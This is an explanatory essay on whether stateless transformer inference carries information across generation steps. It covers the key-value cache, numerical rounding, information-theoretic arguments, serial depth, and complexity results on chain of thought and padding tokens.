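# Whether Stateless Transformer Inference Can Carry Information Across Generation Steps

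## What a language model keeps and what it recomputes between tokens

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of several hundred words takes at least several hundred runs. Most current models use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017.

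People who build or write about transformers often call them stateless, meaning roughly that each run can start afresh from the text, with nothing left over from the run before. The term is useful in software engineering. People also use it in arguments about whether a language model can plan, remember or believe anything, where it covers several different claims. To tell those claims apart, readers need some knowledge of what happens inside one run and what passes from that run to the next.

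### Inside one run

In *information flow in transformers*, a blog post for non-specialists, nostalgebraist gives the example of the text "Fido is a". A good model should make "dog" a likely next word. The word "a" is little help, since almost any noun can follow it. The clue is "Fido", two words back, so something in the network has to bring information from that word to the place where the prediction happens.

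Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. When McCormick (2025) ran GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run", the input had eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and a special marker in front. Rarer words often split into several tokens. For simplicity, we treat "Fido" as a single token, so "Fido is a" has three tokens at three positions.

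The network consists of weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. After training, the developer freezes them. Everything else inside the network is a temporary result computed from the weights and the tokens.

At each position the computation begins with a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the token there. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with about four billion weights, has 34 layers and a vector of 2,560 numbers at each position, according to Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it on:

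new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

After the attention update, the feed-forward part processes the vector at each position separately. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention layer uses the residual stream to compute three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares the query at "a" with the keys at "Fido", "is" and "a", and turns the three scores into shares that add up to one. It then mixes the three values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by fixed weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at "a". If the query at "a" matches the key at "Fido" well, most of the mixture comes from "Fido". Real models run many such comparisons in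 parallel in every layer, each with its own weights.

Information moves between positions under two restrictions. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and in any given layer it can use only what those positions have computed up to that same layer. As nostalgebraist points out, the first layer at "a" therefore receives a version of "Fido" computed without information from any other word. From the second layer on, the information received reflects more than one word. It becomes richer in later layers, but fewer layers then remain in which to use it. Because a position can't draw on later ones, the vectors at "Fido" are the same whatever words follow, so they stay valid as the text grows.

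After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position, here "a", into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then rescales the scores into probabilities, which completes one forward pass.

### From one pass to a whole reply

A forward pass ends in probabilities, and a reply needs actual words. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a loop. Call the user's input S₀ and the text after k steps Sₖ, and let M stand for one use of the model, which takes a text and returns a token. Then

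Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "put this token on the end". With S₀ = "Fido is a", the first step might return "dog". S₁ is then "Fido is a dog", and the next step, which starts from S₁, might return a full stop. The loop goes on until the answer is complete. M is the same function every time, and the only thing that differs from one step to the next is the text that goes in.

Written this way, M looks like a mathematical function, with one output for each input. But chatbots usually give varied answers to the same question, because the token is chosen at random after the forward pass. The same text yields the same probabilities, apart from rounding, and a sampler then draws a token in proportion to them. A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less probable tokens, and at its lowest the software always takes the most probable one. To keep the notation simple,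 Levy and colleagues count the random seed, the number that fixes the outcome of the draw, as part of the call.

Suppose the text so far is "Fido is a", the model gives "dog" 70 per cent and "cat" 2 per cent, and the draw lands on "cat". The next step begins from "Fido is a cat". The chosen token is the only trace of the draw, since the network receives neither the random number nor a record that the choice was unlikely. The next forward pass would be the same if a person had typed "cat" at that place in the same text.

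A language model continues from words it never produced exactly as it would continue from its own, and developers make use of this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call its Claude models from their own software, has an example in which the caller writes the start of Claude's answer to a multiple-choice question, up to the bracket before the letter, and Claude supplies "C".

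### Three time scales

Whether a language model remembers anything depends on the interval considered. Between two tokens of one reply, the weights stay the same and the text grows by one token. The software normally also keeps the keys and values from earlier positions in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

A language model has the text of earlier turns in a conversation only if somebody saves it and includes it in the new input. Programmers who use Anthropic's standard interface have to do this themselves by sending the full history with every request. In Anthropic's example, the first request contains the greeting "Hello, Claude" and has 12 input tokens. The second contains that greeting, Claude's reply "Hello!" and a new question, and has 30 input tokens. Programmers can also invent earlier replies and attribute them to Claude.

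OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", but it offers to store the exchange on its own servers, for 30 days by default, so that the next request can refer to the previous one instead of repeating it. The company still bills every earlier token in the chain as input, which suggests that the model still processes the whole transcript, even when OpenAI stores it. Anthropic is testing a similar service, in which a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

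Some of the text a model generates may be left out of its input on later turns. Reasoning models write a long run of tokens before their answer, and providers differ over whether to include those tokens in later turns. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors, for which earlier reasoning stays in the input by default, and older ones for which the company's software removes it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* illustrates a conversation in which questions and answers carry over but reasoning tokens are dropped, although OpenAI also offers a setting that brings earlier reasoning back on models that support it. Claude models accept at most 200,000 or a million tokens, depending on the version. For conversations that approach the limit, Anthropic offers to replace the older parts with a summary, which the model then uses in place of the original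 text when generating its next reply.

Between separate conversations, the plain model keeps only its weights. Any other memory is a product feature. In April 2024, OpenAI let ChatGPT users ask it to save particular facts for future chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. In April 2025, the company added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles memories without being asked, and in 2026 it began to release a more capable version. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the sources now include past chats, saved notes, standing instructions, files and connected applications such as email, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can open a temporary chat that neither draws on this memory nor adds to it.

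In all of these cases, the memory is stored outside the network and influences a reply by becoming part of its context. The one slower route is through training. If a personal account has the relevant setting switched on, OpenAI may use its chats to improve its models, so a conversation can have some effect on the weights of a later model, but it doesn't change the model in the conversation.

### What "stateless" can mean

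Three claims commonly travel under the one word, and they are true for different reasons.

A language model's weights do not change in use. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, distinguishes them, as most engineers would, from the temporary results and the cache, which change with every step. We can infer little about memory from fixed weights, because a pocket calculator's circuits do not change either, and it can still hold a running total.

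Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models stateless in a different sense. The model stores no lasting record of prompts and outputs, so nothing carries over from one request to the next unless someone sends it again. They conclude that a language model in use has no state transitions in the classical sense, and that agents built on such models lack the continuity that agency requires. The first conclusion does not follow from the premise. What survives between requests depends largely on how a company designs its service, and Anthropic can store a conversation for a few minutes without changing the model. Within a single reply, Sₖ gives way to Sₖ₊₁ hundreds of times, whether or not any record is kept between requests. This looks like a series of state transitions in an ordinary sense, with the text as the state.

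The remaining claim, and the main subject here, is that the weights and the text Sₖ alone determine the probabilities for the next token within one reply. This claim is about the function the network computes, so it holds whether or not the software keeps a cache.

"Text" has to mean every token that enters the network, including some that users of commercial services never see. Ronacher lists the markers that separate speakers, the descriptions of available tools, and reasoning that providers withhold. He also makes the stronger claim that replaying the tokens recovers the words but not the exact internal state the model had built from them, though he allows that he may be missing some subtleties. Levy and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the network produces exactly the same internal states each time it processes the same tokens. Ronacher has a point about customers of commercial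 services, since they don't have the complete sequence. Anyone who has both the complete sequence and the weights can test by experiment whether the states match.

Even if the text determines everything, other information can still pass from step to step. Recurrent networks, an older design, carry a vector forward from each word to the next, and this vector is commonly called a state. The text determines this vector too, given the weights and a fixed starting value, so one could rebuild it at any point by starting again from the first word.

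Opinions differ on what carries information between steps. Levy and colleagues call the tokens the "sole carrier" of state. Others, including nostalgebraist, stress that attention passes a large amount of computation from earlier positions to each new one. *Reading Between the Dots* reports models that solve multi-step problems this way across tokens with no meaningful content, such as a row of dots.

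Both sides agree on how the model works. Levy and colleagues compare it to a person in a room who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard before each loss. Their note for technical readers adds that the person reads the board from the beginning at the start of every cycle, and in doing so reconstructs the mental work behind each word. nostalgebraist, on the other side, grants that the software could discard the stored results after every token and regenerate them from the whole sequence, though this would take much more computation. They disagree about whether a result counts as carried forward when the software could always have rebuilt it from the text.

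## The key-value cache and whether it adds anything to the text

The dispute over whether a result counts as carried forward is mostly about the key-value cache. Suppose the text so far is "Fido is a" and the sampler has just picked "dog". The next forward pass covers four tokens, three of which the network has already processed.

### One step with the cache

At each layer, the network first rescales the residual vectors to a standard size. Call the rescaled vector at position j xⱼ. Three weight matrices, which belong to that layer and stay fixed, turn it into a query, a key and a value:

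qⱼ = Rⱼ(xⱼW_Q)

kⱼ = Rⱼ(xⱼW_K)

vⱼ = xⱼW_V

Rⱼ rotates a vector by angles that depend only on the position number j, which lets word order affect how well a query matches a key. The layer then compares the query at "dog", in position 4, with all four keys, and mixes the four values:

aⱼ = softmax(q₄ · kⱼ / √d)

attention output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing as d grows. If the shares a₁ to a₄ are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the output is 0.6 times the value at "Fido", plus 0.2 times the value at "dog", plus 0.1 times each of the other two values.

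Only two of the eight keys and values in this step, k₄ and v₄, are new. The software reads the other six from the cache, appends the new pair and moves on to the next layer. It can discard the query because later positions attend to earlier keys and values but never to earlier queries (*WUSH-KV*, 2026). Reading so much from memory slows generation, and *PeekKV* (2026) is one of many proposals for shrinking the cache.

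The cache is large. Gemma 3 4B has eight query heads in each layer (a head is one of the comparisons that run in parallel), and each pair of them shares one set of keys and values, which leaves four sets of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

2 (key and value) × 34 layers × 4 heads × 256 dimensions × 2 bytes = 139,264 bytes,

or 136 kilobytes. In 29 of the 34 layers, attention covers only the latest 1,024 tokens, so the software can drop older entries there. The other five layers keep everything, at 20,480 bytes a token. By comparison, Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and 18 bits, a little over two bytes, are enough to record which one it was. It is easy to see why people suspect that the cache has something in it that the text does not.

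### Why the text determines every entry

The proof that the key-value cache adds nothing to the text has two parts. The first shows that the residual vector at position p, at any layer, depends only on the weights and tokens 1 to p.

Before the first layer, the vector at position p depends only on token p, because it is the entry the model looks up for that token. If the vectors entering a layer each depend only on tokens up to their own position, so do the queries, keys and values the layer computes from them. Attention at p mixes values from positions 1 to p, none of which depends on a token after p, and the feed-forward part uses only the vector at p. The layer's output at p therefore depends only on tokens 1 to p. Since each layer's output is the next layer's input, the same argument applies to all 34 layers of Gemma.

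The second part of the argument is an induction over the tokens. Right after the prompt, the cache contains what a fresh pass over the prompt would compute, because the software has just made that pass. Suppose the cache is correct for the first t tokens and one more arrives. By the first part, a fresh pass over all t + 1 tokens would produce the same keys and values at the first t positions as before. At the new position, it would combine them using the same operations as the cached run. The new entries are therefore correct too, and the same reasoning applies to each later token in the reply.

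All of this depends on each position drawing only on itself and earlier words. Some transformers, mostly built for classifying text, let each position draw on later words too. In those models, adding "dog" would change the vectors at "Fido" and make the saved entries outdated. The software also has to keep the cache consistent with the text, which some serving systems do not do.

Qasim and colleagues tested the result on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. Each model answered the same prompt twice, asking for a simple explanation of why the sky is blue, and always took the most probable token. One run used the cache, and the other processed the whole text from scratch at every step. Over 30 tokens, all six pairs of runs matched exactly, and the runs without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The test covered 180 token choices on a single easy question, so it could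 have missed a difference that shows up once in several hundred tokens.

A second test used 500 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark on how a passage continues. This time the researchers used a program that rebuilt the keys and values layer by layer. Five models gave the same prediction on every question with and without the cache. Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.2 per cent with the cache to 25.0 per cent without it, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The program had ignored the 1,024-token limit in Gemma's local layers and the way those layers number positions, so it computed a different function from the original model. In *AnchorKV*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later saved the position number with each vector, at four bytes a token, and rebuilt Gemma's keys and values exactly.

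### Can one saved vector replace the cache?

Qasim and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a single residual vector per token serves every layer. They propose storing this vector instead of the cache, which would reduce storage on Gemma from 139,264 bytes per token to 5,120.

Their own formulas do not support this. The keys and values of layer 20 are computed from the vector that enters layer 20, so someone who has saved that vector can get them with one matrix multiplication each. Getting those of layer 21 requires running layer 20 again, and because layer 20 includes attention, it also requires the vectors that entered layer 20 at all earlier positions. The saved vector can't be used to get the keys and values of layer 19, since the network runs in only one direction.

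Saving a single vector is therefore enough only if that vector is the input to the first layer and the software then reruns the layers. But the model looks up that vector from the token, so saving it is equivalent to saving the token, except that it takes more space.

Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Qasim's, explain that when only one vector is saved per token, the software may have to replay all layers but one to rebuild the cache. As a check, they computed keys and values directly from vectors saved at a different layer, and the results were wrong in all 34 cases where the test applied. On a text of 32,768 tokens, rebuilding the parts of Gemma's cache that cover the full history from one vector per token took 17.0 seconds, only slightly less than the 18.7 seconds needed to process the text from the beginning.

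The alternative is to save the input to every layer, as *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) does, and compute that layer's keys and values from it in one step. This takes half the memory of the cache in older designs, where every query head has its own keys and values. On Gemma it takes more memory than the cache, 170 kilobytes per token against 136. Qasim and colleagues combine the small memory use of the first scheme with a compute estimate of one normalisation and one matrix multiplication per token and layer, which fits only the second scheme.

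In another experiment meant to show that the residual stream carries everything, researchers ran two prompts through a small model, one asking for the capital of Australia and one for the language spoken in France. At one layer of the second run, they replaced the residual vectors with those from the first. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose. This was almost inevitable, because after the swap the remaining layers were processing the first prompt. The vectors at one layer are enough to determine the next token, but computing the token after that starts again at the first layer and also needs keys and values from the layers below the swap.

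### What rounding changes

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. FP16, a common 16-bit number format, has 11 binary digits of precision, so above 2,048 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. The result of a sum can therefore depend on how the additions are grouped. With a cache, the machine processes one new position at a time, whereas without one it processes all positions together, using routines that may group the additions differently.

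Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, measured the effect on three models with two to seven billion weights. The models wrote up to 128 tokens on each of 700 school mathematics problems, under three rules for choosing tokens, including always choosing the most probable one. Five random seeds brought the total to 31,500 pairs of runs in FP16, each with one run using the cache and one without it. The two texts differed in every pair. When the researchers repeated the comparison in FP32, which has 24 binary digits of precision, on 600 problems per model for 32 tokens each, all the tokens matched.

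The FP32 result is more convincing than the FP16 result, because the FP16 figures are inconsistent. Chodavarapu and Xu also ran FP16 on the 32 tokens used for the FP32 comparison, and only about 1 per cent of choices flipped. Even if that is a rate per token, about a quarter of the 128-token texts in the main test should have been identical. The KL divergence between the two probability distributions, which is zero when they are the same, averaged about 0.11 in the smaller test and more than 10 in the main one. At a value of 10, the two runs typically disagree about a token's probability by a factor of some 20,000. In Mistral, one of the three models, the vectors in the two runs were already almost unrelated at the first layer. Rounding errors, which the same study puts at 0.036 per cent for a typical sum, could hardly cause that. Cached runs also solved more problems in eight of nine conditions,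 although rounding errors should not systematically favour correct answers. Chodavarapu and Xu do not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the two runs were already processing different tokens when they were compared, or perhaps the two programs differed in some other way.

| Study | Number format | Models | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim and colleagues | bfloat16; three models with 4-bit weights | six, 135 million to 4 billion weights | 30 tokens, one prompt | no token differed |
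| Chodavarapu and Xu, main test | FP16 | three, 2 to 7 billion | up to 128 tokens, 700 problems | every pair of texts differed |
| Chodavarapu and Xu, precision test | FP16 and FP32 | the same three | 32 tokens, 600 problems per model | about 1 per cent flips in FP16, none in FP32 |

Qasim and colleagues may have seen no flips because of luck and an easy prompt. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of flipping, all 180 tokens would come through unchanged about one time in six. A small error changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, which may seldom happen in a simple explanation of why the sky is blue. The number format cannot explain the result, since bfloat16 has only eight binary digits of precision and is coarser than FP16.

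Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause. In bfloat16, processing a text in two pieces instead of one shifted the scores for the next token by up to 1.25, enough to change the odds between two candidates by a factor of about 3.5. When they rebuilt the cache with the original grouping and order of operations, it gave exactly the same results as the original on 441 test texts across nine models. The size of the error depended on the order of the additions.

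Ronacher's doubt that replaying the tokens restores the exact internal state is reasonable for real hardware. Levy and colleagues hold that replaying does restore it, which is correct for the mathematical function and for machines that repeat the same operations in the same order. The difference matters to anyone who needs identical outputs, but it is unlikely to serve as a hidden memory. A saved entry may retain a faint trace of how the server divided up the text, and Chodavarapu and Xu argue that such errors persist in the cache and affect later tokens. Their evidence is indirect. Copying residual vectors from the cached run into the uncached run at a single step did not make the two runs match, and they did not try swapping the cache entries. Even if they are right, the trace would reflect the server's arithmetic, not anything the model had computed about the problem.

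### Information in the text and information a network can use

Claude Shannon's theory of information, the standard one, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited time to think. Let X be the text, C the cache and W anything one might want to know, such as the answer to a question in the text. Since the weights are fixed and C is a function of X,

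I(W; C | X) = 0,

meaning that someone who has the text learns nothing more about W from the cache. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) derives this for any chain in which one variable affects another only through a third. It also proves a counterpart for single objects, in which a deterministic procedure can add at most a constant amount of information. It follows too that I(W; C) can't exceed I(W; X), a rule that textbooks call the data processing inequality.

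The converse is less obvious. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that different texts almost always give different vectors at the last position. For any two different texts, the distance between their final vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in it. The paper rules out the first case by constructing a choice of weights that gives the two texts different final vectors. It also shows that training by gradient descent, the usual method, does not move the weights into this small set.

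They also looked for exceptions by making about five billion comparisons among 100,000 texts, and found no two with the same final vector in any model they tried. In another test, they recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small without error. Their method works from left to right, using the tokens recovered so far to test candidates for the next one until the computed vector matches the observed one. It therefore needs the vectors at every position.

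The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but in practice the vectors have finite precision. Gemma's final vector has 2,560 entries of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits. At 18 bits per token, there are more possible texts of 2,276 tokens than possible final vectors, so some texts must share a vector, even if no one ever encounters them. The vectors at all positions together have enough capacity to avoid this problem. Apart from rounding, the text and the complete set of internal states therefore determine each other. If the cache adds no Shannon information to the text, the text adds none to the internal states either, and the theory gives no reason to call one the carrier and the other a copy.

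Shannon's measure also doesn't account for the computation needed to work something out. An encrypted message and its key together contain all the information in the original, but a reader has to decrypt the message before using it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the data processing inequality as an apparent paradox of information theory because the inequality seems to rule out gaining anything by computing.

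*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces the unlimited observer with a family V of predictors that somebody could actually run. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average error that any predictor in V achieves at Y when given X, with error measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Let H_V(Y) be the same without X. The usable information in X about Y is

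I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information equals Shannon mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. With a restricted V, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message is the standard example.

For a language model, V might be whatever 34 layers at one position can compute. Suppose a text mentions the Eiffel Tower and, several sentences later, includes a question about the capital of the country where it stands. If the lower layers at "Tower" have already computed "France" and made it available through a key and value, a later position can retrieve it through attention and use its remaining layers to compute "Paris". With only the word "Tower", the later position would have to compute both steps. The stored result adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computation, but it can help a network with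 a fixed number of layers a good deal if it is ready at a low enough layer.

Switching the cache off would not remove this benefit, because the network would recompute "France" at "Tower" on every pass. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Gemma's next prediction can draw on 34,000 layer computations, 34 at each position. The cache lets the machine perform only 34 of them and look up the results of the rest, instead of performing them all again. Levy and colleagues are therefore right that the tokens are the sole carrier if carrying means Shannon information, but they would be wrong if it meant that each new position has only the words to work from. The size of the benefit has to be measured by experiment, since the definition yields a number only after somebody has chosen V and a task.

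### The same argument applied to recurrent networks

Recurrent networks put the case for statelessness to a simple test. Write h for the vector that such a network carries forward and x for the new token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Substituting the formula into itself gives h₃ = f(f(f(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃), and the same expansion works for any length. The tokens therefore determine the vector when h₀ is fixed, yet recurrent networks are still considered to have state.

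A transformer with a cache fits the same pattern. Let Cₜ be the cache after t tokens and g the computation that produces the new keys and values:

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ ⊕ g(Cₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The next-token probabilities likewise depend only on Cₜ₋₁ and xₜ. This describes the same system as the loop in which M takes the text Sₖ and returns a token, but with the state in the cache instead of the text. Both descriptions give the same output apart from rounding.

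A recurrent network's vector stays the same size as the text grows, so it has to lose detail, while a transformer's cache gains an entry for every token. Rebuilding hₜ takes t sequential updates. A transformer can rebuild its cache one layer at a time, processing all positions in parallel, so Gemma needs 34 sequential stages whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. This makes the cache easier to discard and recover than the recurrent network's vector, but both are equally forms of state.

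## How much can be computed before something must be written down

The result "France", stored at "Tower", helps a later position only if it is computed at a low enough layer. Attention carries information forward through the text and up through the layers, never down. What layer 10 adds to the residual stream at "Tower" goes into the keys and values of layer 11, so later positions can read it from layer 11 onward. Gemma has 34 layers, which leaves those positions 24 layers to get from "France" to "Paris". If "France" first appeared at layer 33, only the last layer could use it.

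The last layer's output is not used to compute any key or value. It can affect later positions only through the chosen token, which enters the first layer at the next position.

This seems wasteful during text generation. When the first layer starts work on "is", the cache already holds the keys and values of all 34 layers at "Fido", but the first layer can use only its own. As nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, this restriction comes from training. A training text is complete from the start, so the hardware can process all its positions together, layer by layer. If the first layer at "is" needed the last layer's result from "Fido", the hardware would have to finish each position before starting the next, as it does with recurrent networks.

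### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of computations that must happen one after another because each uses the result of the last. If each layer counts as one computation, a forward pass through L layers has a serial depth of L. Every step in the pass goes from one layer to the next, at the same position or a later one, so no chain of steps can be longer than the number of layers. A longer text gives each layer more to combine but does not lengthen the chain. A key at layer 20 has 19 layers of computation behind it, however long it has been in the cache.

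The longest chain of sequential layers grows when the model writes a token that depends on what it has computed, because the next pass can run that result through another L layers. After T such tokens, the chain has about L × T layers, so Gemma can go from 34 layers to about 3,400 by writing 100 tokens. Each token has to record a result that a later pass uses. If the model wrote a dot every time, the next input would not depend on what the last pass had computed, and the depth would stay at L.

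"Layer" is a loose unit, since designers can split or merge layers as they like. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead, each of which combines at most two numbers. Adding n numbers then takes about log₂ n rounds, because one can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 4B reading T tokens, they calculate a depth of at most

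6,036 + 10 log₂ T,

which comes to 6,206 at the model's maximum length. Going from about 1,000 tokens of text to 131,000 adds only 70 operations to the longest chain. These are upper bounds, since a cleverer arrangement of the same function might be shallower. In a recurrent network the depth grows with T itself.

### A chain of twelve lookups

Suppose a text says that in a company, A reports to B, B reports to C, and so on up to M. A model with four layers must name the person twelve levels above A. Assume that each reporting record is a single token and that each layer can do one lookup, which means finding a person's record and fetching the manager's name.

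In the first pass, layer 1 finds B, layer 2 finds C, layer 3 finds D and layer 4 finds E. No layers remain, so the model writes "E". In the second pass, layer 1 starts from E, and after four more lookups the model writes "I". The third pass reaches M, which is the answer. Twelve lookups therefore take three passes, with intermediate results written down after the fourth and eighth lookups.

If the model had written a dot instead of "E", the second pass would have got no further than the first. Layer 1 at the dot cannot read the E that layer 4 found. Layer 4 can read at most D from the previous position, where layer 3 stored it.

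All this assumes that the model follows the chain one link at a time. It could do better by processing the records in parallel. Suppose the list runs from the top of the company down, so that every record comes after the record of the manager it names. In layer 1, the model looks up the manager's record for each record and copies the name it finds there. Each record now points two levels up, so A's record points to C instead of B. Layer 2 doubles the steps to four levels, and layer 3 doubles them to eight. At the position of the question, layer 3 can use A's four-level step to reach E, and layer 4 can use E's eight-level step to reach M, so the model needs only one pass and writes only the answer.

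With this method, four layers can cover up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 levels, and L layers can cover up to 2^L − 1. For Gemma that is about 17 billion, far more records than it could read. Showing that a task needs written steps therefore requires ruling out parallel shortcuts as well as counting the links in the chain. The shortcut exists here because two lookups combine into one longer lookup of the same kind, but many problems have no known equivalent.

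### How much fits in a token

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17, bits. It is passed back to the network's first layer in place of a much larger vector, which in Gemma has 40,960 bits, although nobody knows how many of those are useful. Tokens in ordinary prose seldom carry close to 17 bits. If the grammar and the topic leave two equally likely continuations, the choice between them carries one bit. Random sampling also makes the token a less reliable record of what the network computed.

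In the company example, the next pass needed only a name. A calculation with several running totals would take more tokens, each requiring a separate forward pass. Later positions can still read everything below the top layer at full width. After the model has written "E", for example, the upper layers of the second pass can read B, C and D as vectors from the earlier position. Attention therefore gives later positions far more information than the token does, but too late in the pass to do much more with it, while the little information in the token is available to every layer.

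A model's vocabulary can also fit a task badly, and *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A tokenizer that splits "Strawberry" into "Straw" and "berry" hides the letters the model has to count, and the model may have no convenient token for an intermediate result it needs to record. When the researchers reformatted strings so that each item to be counted became its own token, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did better than the larger o1. Poor formatting reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The experiments treat commercial models as black boxes, so they show that tokenization matters for counting but not which of the two problems is responsible.

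### The theorems

Complexity theorists study how the resources a problem requires grow with the input length n. They usually compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. These circuits may include gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. Without majority gates, the class is AC⁰, which is smaller because it excludes problems such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

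According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. This limits them less than some writers suggest. Adding n numbers is a standard example of a problem that TC⁰ circuits solve, yet Zhang and colleagues list addition and comparison among the things these transformers cannot do on inputs of unlimited length.

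Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove what changes when a model may write t(n) intermediate tokens before answering:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) stands for everything that some transformer can decide with that many tokens. On the left is what a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can decide in about t(n) steps, and on the right is what it can decide with the stated amount of memory. They also prove that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about t(n)² + n² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The consequences depend on how fast t(n) grows:

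| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most L, the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| about n | everything a finite-state machine can, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| any power of n | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. To imitate it, the transformer writes the current state as a token. In the next pass, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward part computes the new state from that symbol and the current state. To imitate a full Turing machine, the transformer also keeps the machine's state in the text. Each token records one change to the tape, and attention finds the most recent change at the place the machine is reading.

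The proofs of the upper bounds correspond to the two ways of running a language model, without a cache and with one. For the bound on memory, the Turing machine saves only the tokens, recomputes everything else for each new token, and then erases its working memory. For the bound on time, it keeps every key and value on a tape.

In all these results, the number of bits in each internal number can grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to count positions. The upper bounds hold for ordinary transformer designs, but the constructions need three idealisations: attention split equally among the best matches, attention that excludes the current position, and a normalisation step that can pick out part of the residual vector. The finite-state construction does not need attention to exclude the current position.

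*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition, which is closer to real hardware. Under these assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth stays within AC⁰ if it writes at most about log n tokens. If it writes T tokens, where T can be any power of n, it can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can. The construction evaluates one gate per pass and writes down its value, so the next pass can read that value and use the network's full depth again. The circuit's wiring is built into the vectors that mark positions, so the theorem allows a different network for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths.

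A few tokens add little computational power in theory because a wide circuit can try every sequence the model might have written, all in parallel, and keep the consistent one. With two symbols and log₂ n tokens, there are only n sequences to try, but a vocabulary of 128,000 allows about two quadrillion sequences of just three tokens. No real network could try that many in parallel, so the theorem does not imply that a few tokens are useless in practice.

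Deciding whether a list of n shuffles returns five cups to their starting positions, for example, seems to require written steps. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a transformer can record the current one in a single token after each shuffle, using about n tokens in total. Without intermediate tokens, no fixed-depth transformer within the theorem's precision limits can solve the problem for every n unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

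Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. Three are thought to need step-by-step computation, and the fourth, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division, can be done in parallel. In one condition the network wrote the partial results and got them back as input. In another it had to predict the same partial results during training, one at each input position, but did not get them back. The second condition controls for the possibility that written steps help only by giving the network more to learn from. On a version of the shuffling task, only the networks that got their partial results back did well. Networks trained only on final answers mostly scored about 20 per cent, the rate for guessing among five options.

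Another of the three serial tasks was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. One layer was enough when the model wrote out its steps. This task is weaker evidence that the work must be done step by step, because a known shortcut for prime moduli reduces the exponent first. By the study's own account, its version also does not quite meet the conditions under which the problem is thought to be hard.

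### Blank tokens add width

A model can also receive extra blank positions, for example after the question. No blank depends on an earlier output, so the hardware can process them all in parallel without adding serial depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ when the number of blanks can grow as any power of the input length n. Earlier work had shown only that they could solve no problems outside TC⁰.

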